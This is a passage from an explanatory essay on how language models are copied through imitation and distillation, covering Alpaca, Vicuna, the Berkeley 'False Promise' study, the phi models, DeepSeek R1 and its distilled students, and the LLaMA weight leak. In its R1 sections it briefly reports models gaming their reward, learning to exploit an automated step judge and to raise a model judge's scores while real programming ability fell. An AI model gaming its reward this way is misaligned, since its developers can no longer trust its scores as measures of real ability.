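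Unlike Hinton's student models, an imitation model has only the teacher's text, without its probabilities. If the teacher would begin its answer with "Yes" 70 percent of the time and "No" 30 percent of the time, a single answer shows only one of those words. The student needs many answers to similar prompts to learn the proportion.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described a model trained this way at Stanford. The base model was a 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta whose weights had leaked soon after Meta offered them to researchers. The teacher was text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold access to. The team showed the teacher examples from a set of 175 human-written pairs of requests and answers, and asked it for more. They collected 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three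 hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

The five student authors then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to its teacher's 89. Taori and colleagues said the result surprised them and warned that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also noticed that Alpaca made false claims more often than its teacher, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. The researchers prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to develop competing models from its outputs.

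LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed at the end of the month. LMSYS, a team from several universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300, and the team got the answers for free without sending OpenAI any queries.

To measure the result, LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, grade answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 percent, and LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote, it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The scale was also generous, since in a separate comparison plain LLaMA, with no fine-tuning, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak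 at mathematics and reasoning.

The low prices also left out pretraining, the most expensive part of the work. By LMSYS's figures, Meta used 82,000 chip-hours to pretrain the LLaMA model that Alpaca was built on, compared with 24 for Alpaca's fine-tuning.

Even so, many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies could not keep their advantage. In May an anonymous person leaked a memo by a Google researcher, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, which claimed that open-source developers were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

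### Copying style and copying ability

Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the belief directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers. They varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Most of the data was a broad mix of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. For comparison, they made a narrow set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated from ten examples.

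About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the team added more data. Students trained on the broad data also did no better than their own base models, and sometimes did worse, on three tests with right and wrong answers: a general knowledge exam (MMLU), a set of short programming problems (HumanEval) and a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions).

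The Natural Questions scores show the difference between broad and narrow imitation. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad conversations | 6,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT when trained on the narrow data, but lost 5 points when trained on the broad data. Some of this change may be due to answer format, because the test accepts only an exact match and conversational training encourages longer replies. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that conversational training conflicted with what the tests required.

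They measured style separately, by checking how often a student's answer had the same features as ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. Since ChatGPT's answers to a prompt vary, they also compared two of them with each other.

| Feature | LLaMA before imitation | Student after 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
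| Takes an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the student's answers resembled ChatGPT's almost as closely as two ChatGPT answers resembled each other. In one of the paper's examples, both models answer a technical question about two machine learning methods with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the student's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd's, which also casts doubt on Vicuna's 92 percent.

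The students copied some useful behavior. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid abusive language and decline some requests, and students trained on more of its answers also became less toxic. Someone who downloaded one of these students got a model that behaved more like ChatGPT but had only LLaMA's knowledge and problem-solving ability.

### What fine-tuning adds to a base model

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the result to the difference in scale between the two stages of training. LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, and the largest imitation set was less than a six-thousandth of that size. They argued that a model gets its knowledge and abilities mainly from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it to use them.

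The narrow experiment fits this account. Six thousand questions could have contained the answers to only a small part of the test, so the improved scores must have come largely from facts that LLaMA had already learned but had failed to produce in the right form. The account may also explain why imitation can make a model less truthful. If the teacher model has learned when India last won an Olympic hockey medal and the student has not, training on the teacher's reply cannot connect the date to anything the student has learned. It still rewards the student for stating a date confidently, so after many such examples the student may learn to guess.

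Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team led from Meta, had reached a similar view in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from internet forums and their own writing. People judged its answers equal to GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases. They also preferred it to a version of Alpaca of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a developer with a strong base model hardly needs a rival's answers to make a pleasant chatbot. But *LIMA*'s evidence came from people's preferences, the kind of judgement that crowd workers in the Berkeley study had got wrong.

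In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (October 2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested the proposal on problems with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy got 14.7 percent right and the second got 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged the answers, it preferred the first copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the second copy's 0.24 percent of the time.

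Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining as the team added more. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task, so every tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by the same factor. The largest set of mathematics problems had only 7,500 examples, and the curve has to flatten before it reaches 100 percent. Within that range, fine-tuning improved reasoning as well as style. The team called the LIMA hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

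### The two conclusions of *The False Promise*

People often cite the Berkeley paper as having shown that imitation does not work. It drew two narrower conclusions, and they have fared differently.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a student model could match ChatGPT across the board only with an enormous and varied set of imitation data, approaching the scale of pretraining. How much data is needed depends on its quality. They used conversations that happened to be available, and acknowledged that a better choice of prompts might achieve more with less. They also trained only on finished answers, and did not test having the teacher model grade the student's own attempts.

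The paper also found that a better base model matters more than additional imitation data. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger LLaMA steadily raised scores on the same tests where extra data had not helped. The comparison is rough, since LLaMA also differed from GPT-2 in its training data and design, but the conclusion doesn't depend on how anyone collects imitation data. The paper noted that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the behaviour of the other's chatbot. A company like OpenAI was therefore protected from imitation only while its base model stayed well ahead of the ones its rivals could get.

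Nor did either conclusion rule out copying a single skill, which the paper found far more feasible.

### Training on explanations and textbooks

The conversations on ShareGPT were written for the people who asked the questions, and researchers soon tried prompting a teacher model for text better suited to a student model. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft trained a student on GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers. A school mathematics problem shows why this might help. James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer alone, 624, gives the student one number to imitate, which it could reach in many wrong ways. An explanation gives it 3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 a week and 12 × 52 = 624 a year. Each step follows from the ones before it, so the student can learn to predict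 them one at a time.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from another group at Microsoft, introduced phi-1, a small model that writes short programs in Python. The team trained it from scratch on 6 billion tokens of web code filtered for educational value and just under a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 tended to repeat the same few lessons, the team specified topics, audiences and function names to vary its output.

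With 1.3 billion weights and four days of pretraining on eight chips, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the HumanEval programming problems. GPT-3.5, which had written training material for phi-1, had a reported score of 47 percent. Fine-tuning on exercises had raised phi-1's score from 29 percent, which led to suspicion that some of the exercises were close to the test problems.

Gunasekar and colleagues looked for such cases. They found only false matches when they searched for shared runs of 13 words, but when they compared the programs' structure, they found close matches for 71 of the 164 test problems. They removed the matching exercises, retrained phi-1, and compared both versions with StarCoder, an open model about twelve times as large.

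| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match among the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The retrained model did just as well overall, so phi-1 had not simply memorised the answers. Even after the team removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises, it scored 45.1 percent. But phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its exercises, and on the others the two models were about level. StarCoder also did much better on the problems that resembled the exercises, which suggests that they were easier or more conventional. The two models were also about level on 50 deliberately unusual problems that a separate team wrote to test them. GPT-4 graded phi-1's solutions at 52 percent and StarCoder's at 51. The paper calls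 phi-1's score significantly higher, which is hard to accept for a gap of one point. It is still impressive that so small a model could keep up.

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They trained the next version, phi-1.5, also with 1.3 billion weights, on 20 billion more tokens of synthetic text, meaning text that a model had written. Phi-1.5 solved 40.2 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, by writing small programs, while Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, solved 14.6 percent. A version of phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text solved fewer than 3 percent, so the synthetic text made most of the difference. On the general knowledge exam, phi-1.5 scored 37.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 45.3 percent.

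GSM8K had been public since 2021, so its problems or close copies of them could have been in any model's training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same difficulty from human writers. Almost every model in the phi family did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, as did most models from the French company Mistral. The paper reports that the score of phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5, dropped by 6 percent. But phi-2 solved about half of the new problems, roughly as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the published scores overstated such models' ability, but that the models could still reason at this level.

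### A student that passed its teacher

In December 2024, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues reported the strongest result of the series in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on web text, code, books and about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, and named GPT-4o as its teacher.

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
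| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

To rule out leaked test questions, Abdin and colleagues also tested Phi-4 on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting data. Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models, but not higher than those that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

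A student model can outperform its teacher because its makers can train it on the better of the teacher's answers. The Microsoft team ran the programs the teacher wrote and kept those that worked. For many other questions, they collected several answers and took the most common one. If a teacher is right 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right 68 percent of the time. Selecting answers in these ways works best where a computer can check the answer or the teacher is more often right than wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming.

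Training on synthetic text works badly for facts. Phi-4's developers trained an experimental model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-4's predecessor, which was similar in size but had also been trained on web text. The experimental model scored 12.1 points higher in programming and 4.9 higher in mathematics, but 14.8 lower on trivia questions. A student model can learn a method for solving equations from a limited set of examples because the same method applies to any number of problems, but its training data has to include each separate fact, such as each country's capital.

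Phi-4 is therefore relevant to the first Berkeley conclusion. Its synthetic text alone was more than 2,500 times the size of Berkeley's largest set of imitation data. That amount is unwieldy for a university group, but a large company could manage it. The resulting student model had the teacher's skill in some subjects but very little of its factual knowledge.

### What researchers believed at the end of 2024

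By then few researchers still thought that anyone could copy a leading model for a few hundred dollars. The common view was that imitation transferred style cheaply and single skills at moderate cost, but that broad ability had to come mainly from a good base model. It was still unclear how far reasoning could spread through imitation. In September OpenAI had introduced o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), by a team mainly from Shanghai, reported in November that a base model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 models had beaten o1-preview on a difficult mathematics competition. The actual teacher was a sibling model, o1-mini, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) pointed out, and because o1-mini also beat o1-preview on that competition, the result did not show that the student had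 surpassed its teacher.

These results all come from old models. The Berkeley student models started from LLaMA and GPT-2, their teacher was the ChatGPT of early 2023, and even phi-4 is far behind the open models of 2026. The scores are weak evidence of how much a current base model would learn from a current teacher. The Berkeley paper's second conclusion implies that it should learn more, and in 2025 student models trained on written-out reasoning overturned much of the pessimism about whether ability can be copied.

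## 2025: training on written-out reasoning

The imitation models of 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's responses, which were mostly finished answers. In late 2024, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ became available. These models write out their work before they answer, trying an approach, checking it, and going back if it fails. This text is called a reasoning trace. OpenAI hid o1's full traces from its customers, but other developers showed theirs, and anyone could collect them as training data.

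In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model at about o1's level, along with six smaller models trained on its output. One test of these student models was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high school students. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the 2024 problems. GPT-4o, the teacher of phi-4, solved 9.3 percent. The Berkeley student models of 2023 had shown much smaller gains.

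### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so it gives a student model at most log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits of information. R1's training examples in mathematics average about 6,100 tokens. The imitation loss has one term per token, so a reasoning trace trains the student on thousands of tokens, compared with a few for the answer alone. Many of the trace's tokens are ordinary words that the student would have predicted anyway, but the rest include every choice of method and every intermediate result.

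As a rough illustration, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the student gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It then reaches the right answer in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of attempts. If training on traces raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it succeeds in about 60 percent. Traces also show how to recover from an error, which a polished solution leaves out. A student that still goes wrong on one step in five but corrects half of its mistakes gets 90 percent of steps right, and succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of attempts.

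Writing a longer reasoning trace itself helps. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a student model that has learned to write long traces does more computation on each problem.

When a computer can check answers, developers can also filter traces, as phi-4's developers had filtered programs. DeepSeek had its model write several traces for each question and kept only those with correct answers. A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, but when there are 1,000 possible answers, a trace with an uncorrected mistake will seldom reach the right one.

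### Distillation against reinforcement learning

R1 got its own ability mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and each one receives a reward r, chiefly for a correct final answer. The size of the correction depends on how an attempt did compared with the other 15:

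A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Training then makes the tokens in each right attempt more likely (A = 1.73) and those in each wrong one less likely (A = −0.58). If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16, so it will usually learn nothing from the hard problems it most needs to learn from. Training on a stronger model's trace lets it learn from these problems every time.

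Guo and colleagues first applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, without first showing it any examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its attempts grew longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" and reconsider. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team added rounds of fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8 percent.

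The team assembled 804,745 examples to train the students. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The set totals about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times Berkeley's largest set. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The team then fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Llama family on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

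To test whether a student model could have done as well without a teacher, the researchers trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

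The gap on the AIME is worth almost eight of the 30 problems. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since DeepSeek scores the AIME by averaging 64 attempts at each problem. But the distilled model had the advantage of learning from R1, whose reinforcement learning ran on a base model 20 times as large. The comparison shows how much further a follower gets with a strong teacher than alone, at least with DeepSeek's recipe. It doesn't show that distillation could replace reinforcement learning, which produced the R1 that the distilled model copied. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that distillation is economical, but that progress beyond the teacher may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

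The smallest student had 1.5 billion weights and scored 28.9 on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's claim that it is better than the best closed models is true only in mathematics, and only against models that do not write traces. It scored 33.8 on graduate science, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9, and about half of GPT-4o's score in programming.

### A thousand examples or a million

Other groups soon asked how many traces a student needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and tended to have long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's price, excluding the cost of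 the base model and the 59,000 traces. The model's AIME score rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15, compared with the teacher's 18. Training on all 59,000 examples did not improve the results substantially further, while training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results.

Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long the model kept thinking. When it tried to stop, their program deleted the marker that ends the trace and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work. This raised the score by two problems, to 56.7 percent. Accuracy rose as the model wrote more, and they presented this curve as a replication of o1's best-known property. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes this, attributing the curve mainly, and perhaps entirely, to the other half of the method, which cuts the model off at a maximum length.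 A model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished. The paper also finds the same curve in models that never trained on a trace. The criticism of the curve is fair, but it doesn't affect the jump from 8 problems to 15.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. The team started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that existing models solved too easily, and kept 817. The solutions came from R1, other models and people, and the team selected those with clear steps and frequent checking. Training on these examples raised the AIME score of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights from 16.5 to 57.1. Training the same model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered its score to 6.5, while training it on 114,000 R1 traces raised it to 50.2. The ordinary solutions lacked the long, self-checking reasoning of the other two sets. All three sets showed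 intermediate steps, so the steps alone can't explain the difference.

Ye and colleagues therefore propose that a modern base model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a few good demonstrations are enough to make it reason. Zhou and colleagues had made a similar claim about conversational style, and this extends it to mathematics. But counting only the 817 examples understates what the method required, because the team needed R1 and similar models to judge which problems were hard and to write many of the solutions.

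By contrast, the largest of these projects, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions, answers and teachers. It then built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers to each question, and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on it.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Weights | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1 | 804,745 | 32 billion | 72.6 |
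| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 32 billion | 50.0, or 56.7 with "Wait" |
| LIMO | R1, other models, people | 817 | 32 billion | 57.1 |
| OpenThinker3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 7 billion | 69.0 |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. s1 reports a score of 26.7 for its starting model and LIMO reports 16.5 for the same model, because s1 scored a single attempt and LIMO averaged 16. The 2024 exam was also public before most of these base models finished training, so its questions may have been in their training data. OpenThinker3 scored 69.0 on the 2024 exam and 53.3 on the 2025 one, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student scored 51.3 and 38.0, though the later exam may simply have been harder. Still, a thousand traces were enough for a large improvement, and more and better data brought a much smaller student close to the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight one.

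Guha and colleagues also found that discarding wrong answers made no significant difference. In their mathematics experiments, examples that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 61.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 64.8. The s1 results support this, since only 53.6 percent of its traces were correct by the team's own grading. So being able to filter out wrong answers, which seemed to be a special advantage of checkable subjects, may matter less than the traces themselves. A trace that ends in the wrong answer can still consist mostly of sound steps. Filtering also tends to remove the hardest questions, because the teacher gets those wrong, and both the s1 and LIMO teams found hard questions especially useful.

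### What the base model has to supply

The Berkeley team concluded in 2023 that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data. LIMO reports a cleaner test of this than the Berkeley team could run. Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size and design on the same 817 examples. The older Qwen1.5 had seen less mathematical text in pretraining, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0 on the AIME, while Qwen2.5 scored 57.1.

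DeepSeek's student models fit the same pattern. The Llama-based student, with 70 billion weights, scored 70.0 on the AIME, slightly less than the Qwen-based student half its size.

Much of the change after 2023 therefore happened before anyone collected reasoning traces. By Ye and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, more than three times the entire training text of the LLaMA model used for the Berkeley student models. Some of that newer text may come from other models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in DeepSeek's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not include such text on purpose. A base model can pick up some of a rival's ability this way before its makers decide to distill anything.

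### When a better teacher makes a worse student

It seems obvious that the strongest teacher would produce the strongest student, but several experiments found otherwise. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study at Apple, trained a large number of teacher and student pairs, from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, and fitted a formula. In slightly simplified form it is:

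L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's size and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The second term is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls relative to the student's. Improving the teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. For example, with invented numbers, if a better teacher cuts L_T from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the shortfall from 0.10 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.55.

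The same study compared distillation with ordinary training. Given enough data and computing power, ordinary training always did at least as well. Distillation was more efficient only up to a limit that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Building a teacher to make just one student is therefore a waste of money, but someone copying a rival's model can use a teacher the rival has already paid for.

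Busbridge and colleagues worked with pretraining, and their students saw the teacher's full probabilities. Their numbers do not carry over to reasoning traces, but the same kind of gap appears there too. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of each student learned from the long traces of a reasoning model, and the other from short solutions by an ordinary model. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

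| Student's weights | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Long traces helped the largest student model a great deal but hurt the three smallest. The team found that the tokens the long traces had made more likely were mostly markers of style, such as "wait" and "but". A large student had evidently learned to do something useful after writing "wait", while a small one may have picked up the word without the skill, much as the Berkeley student models picked up ChatGPT's lists and summaries.

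The comparison of teachers of different sizes gives weaker evidence. The smallest student scored 20.4 with a small teacher and 16.9 with a larger one, but for a student with 3 billion weights, the choice made almost no difference.

Size matters less for some students and training mixes, though. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a 1.5-billion-weight model that specialised in mathematics, and DeepSeek's smallest student, which did well on R1's traces, started from a model of that kind. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions also raised the 3-billion-weight student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Even among strong teachers, the one with the higher benchmark scores does not always produce the better students. In the OpenThoughts experiments, students of QwQ-32B did better on average than students of R1, although R1 beats QwQ by 8 points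 on graduate science and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Guha and colleagues do not establish why.

### Training a student on its own attempts

Every trace shows what to do after the teacher's own earlier steps. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a position that none of its training covered. One answer is to let the student write the attempt and have the teacher grade it, which the Berkeley team had left untested. In the version known as on-policy distillation, the loss for an attempt is:

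L = Σ_t [log q(y_t) − log p(y_t)]

Here q is the student's probability for each token it wrote and p is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, that token adds 3.9, and training makes it less likely. A token adds nothing if both give it the same probability. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own mistakes, but it gets a score for every token instead of one reward for the whole attempt.

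Li and colleagues argue that small student models learn better from short solutions because these are closer to what the models would write themselves. If so, small models should gain the most from this method, which uses only text they wrote.

It requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these, but a customer who sees only finished answers usually can't and has to prompt the teacher for a written grade instead.

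### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, science questions and programming contests. R1's gains depended heavily on how easily its work could be checked. In programming contests, R1 beat 96 percent of human entrants, compared with 59 percent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot made from the same base. On a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2, compared with 42.0 for DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on such repairs because checking them takes so long. For writing, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, they used another model as the judge. They did this only in the last 400 steps of training, because with longer training the model learned to get higher scores from the judge while its programming got worse.

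There is even less evidence on the students. Almost 178,000 of DeepSeek's examples were general ones, such as creative writing and role play, but its published scores for the students cover only mathematics, science and programming. There is some sign of transfer between subjects, since LIMO's training problems were all mathematical but its score on graduate science rose from 48.0 to 66.7. OpenThinker3, however, had a weakness resembling phi-4's trouble with trivia. It beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by more than 12 points on average, but scored lower, 10.2 to 12.4, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects.

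It is harder to judge long tasks for AI agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Unless it can repair its errors, a student that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a ten-step problem 90 percent of the time, but a 200-step task only 13 percent of the time. R1 could not use tools, and the student scores above all come from problems that a model answers in one go, so they are weak evidence about the work that agents do in 2026.

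### Rebuilding o1

R1 was also a replication of OpenAI's o1, released four months after OpenAI introduced that model in September 2024 and described its method only as large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On the 2025 exam, held after R1 was trained, it scored 75 percent to o1's 80 percent. R1 was well behind on short factual questions, scoring 30.1 percent to o1's 47.0 percent. DeepSeek estimated that turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model and earlier trials on smaller models.

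DeepSeek had no recipe to follow. Muennighoff and colleagues list the approaches that various groups tried after o1, including tree search and teams of cooperating models. DeepSeek tried tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations of a solution, as chess and Go programs do with moves, but there were far too many continuations. It also tried rewarding each step separately, but steps are hard to define and harder to judge automatically, and the model learned to exploit the judge. Rewarding little more than the final answer worked best.

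OpenAI has since alleged that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's models to develop R1. One of DeepSeek's experiments shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning without any text from o1. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, and so cannot have been trained on o1's traces. The resulting model scored 22.3 on the AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. The experiment does not rule out the use of text from OpenAI's earlier models, nor does it show what went into R1's much larger base model.

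A follower that copies neither text nor method still learns that the thing can be done, and that alone can justify a project. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million on a project that would be worth $30 million if it worked. It thinks there is a one in four chance that a working method exists, and a 60 percent chance of finding it if it does. The expected return is 0.25 × 0.6 × 30, or $4.5 million, so the project is a bad bet. After a rival announces success, the first probability becomes 1 and the expected return rises to $18 million. The project is now worth funding, even though nobody on the team has learned anything about how to do it. DeepMind and Google may have changed their minds in a similar way after GPT-3.

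The announcement also changes how a team interprets its own failures. After two failed approaches, a team that might otherwise have decided the goal was out of reach concludes only that those two were wrong, and tries a third.

It is hard to tell how much of the four months this explains. OpenAI's mention of reinforcement learning hinted at the method, and its published scores gave others a target. DeepSeek was also already close, since its researchers had developed the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for R1 before building the model.

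DeepSeek then published the method and weights that OpenAI had withheld, so later followers no longer had to guess the method. OpenThinker3 came out in June 2025, nine months after o1-preview, with public training data. The model, which has 7 billion weights, scored 69.0 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 44.6 for o1-preview, but it was still almost 20 points behind on graduate science.

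## 2023 to 2026: released weights cannot be recalled

DeepSeek chose to let anyone download R1's weights. Meta had been more selective with LLaMA, the family of models behind Alpaca, Vicuna and Berkeley's student models, and in February 2023 invited researchers to apply for the weights. About a week after it began taking applications, someone posted the files on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the post led to the full set of models, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion weights.

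The files spread as a torrent. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Anyone who completed the download had the same files as an approved researcher.

### Why nobody can patch a copied model

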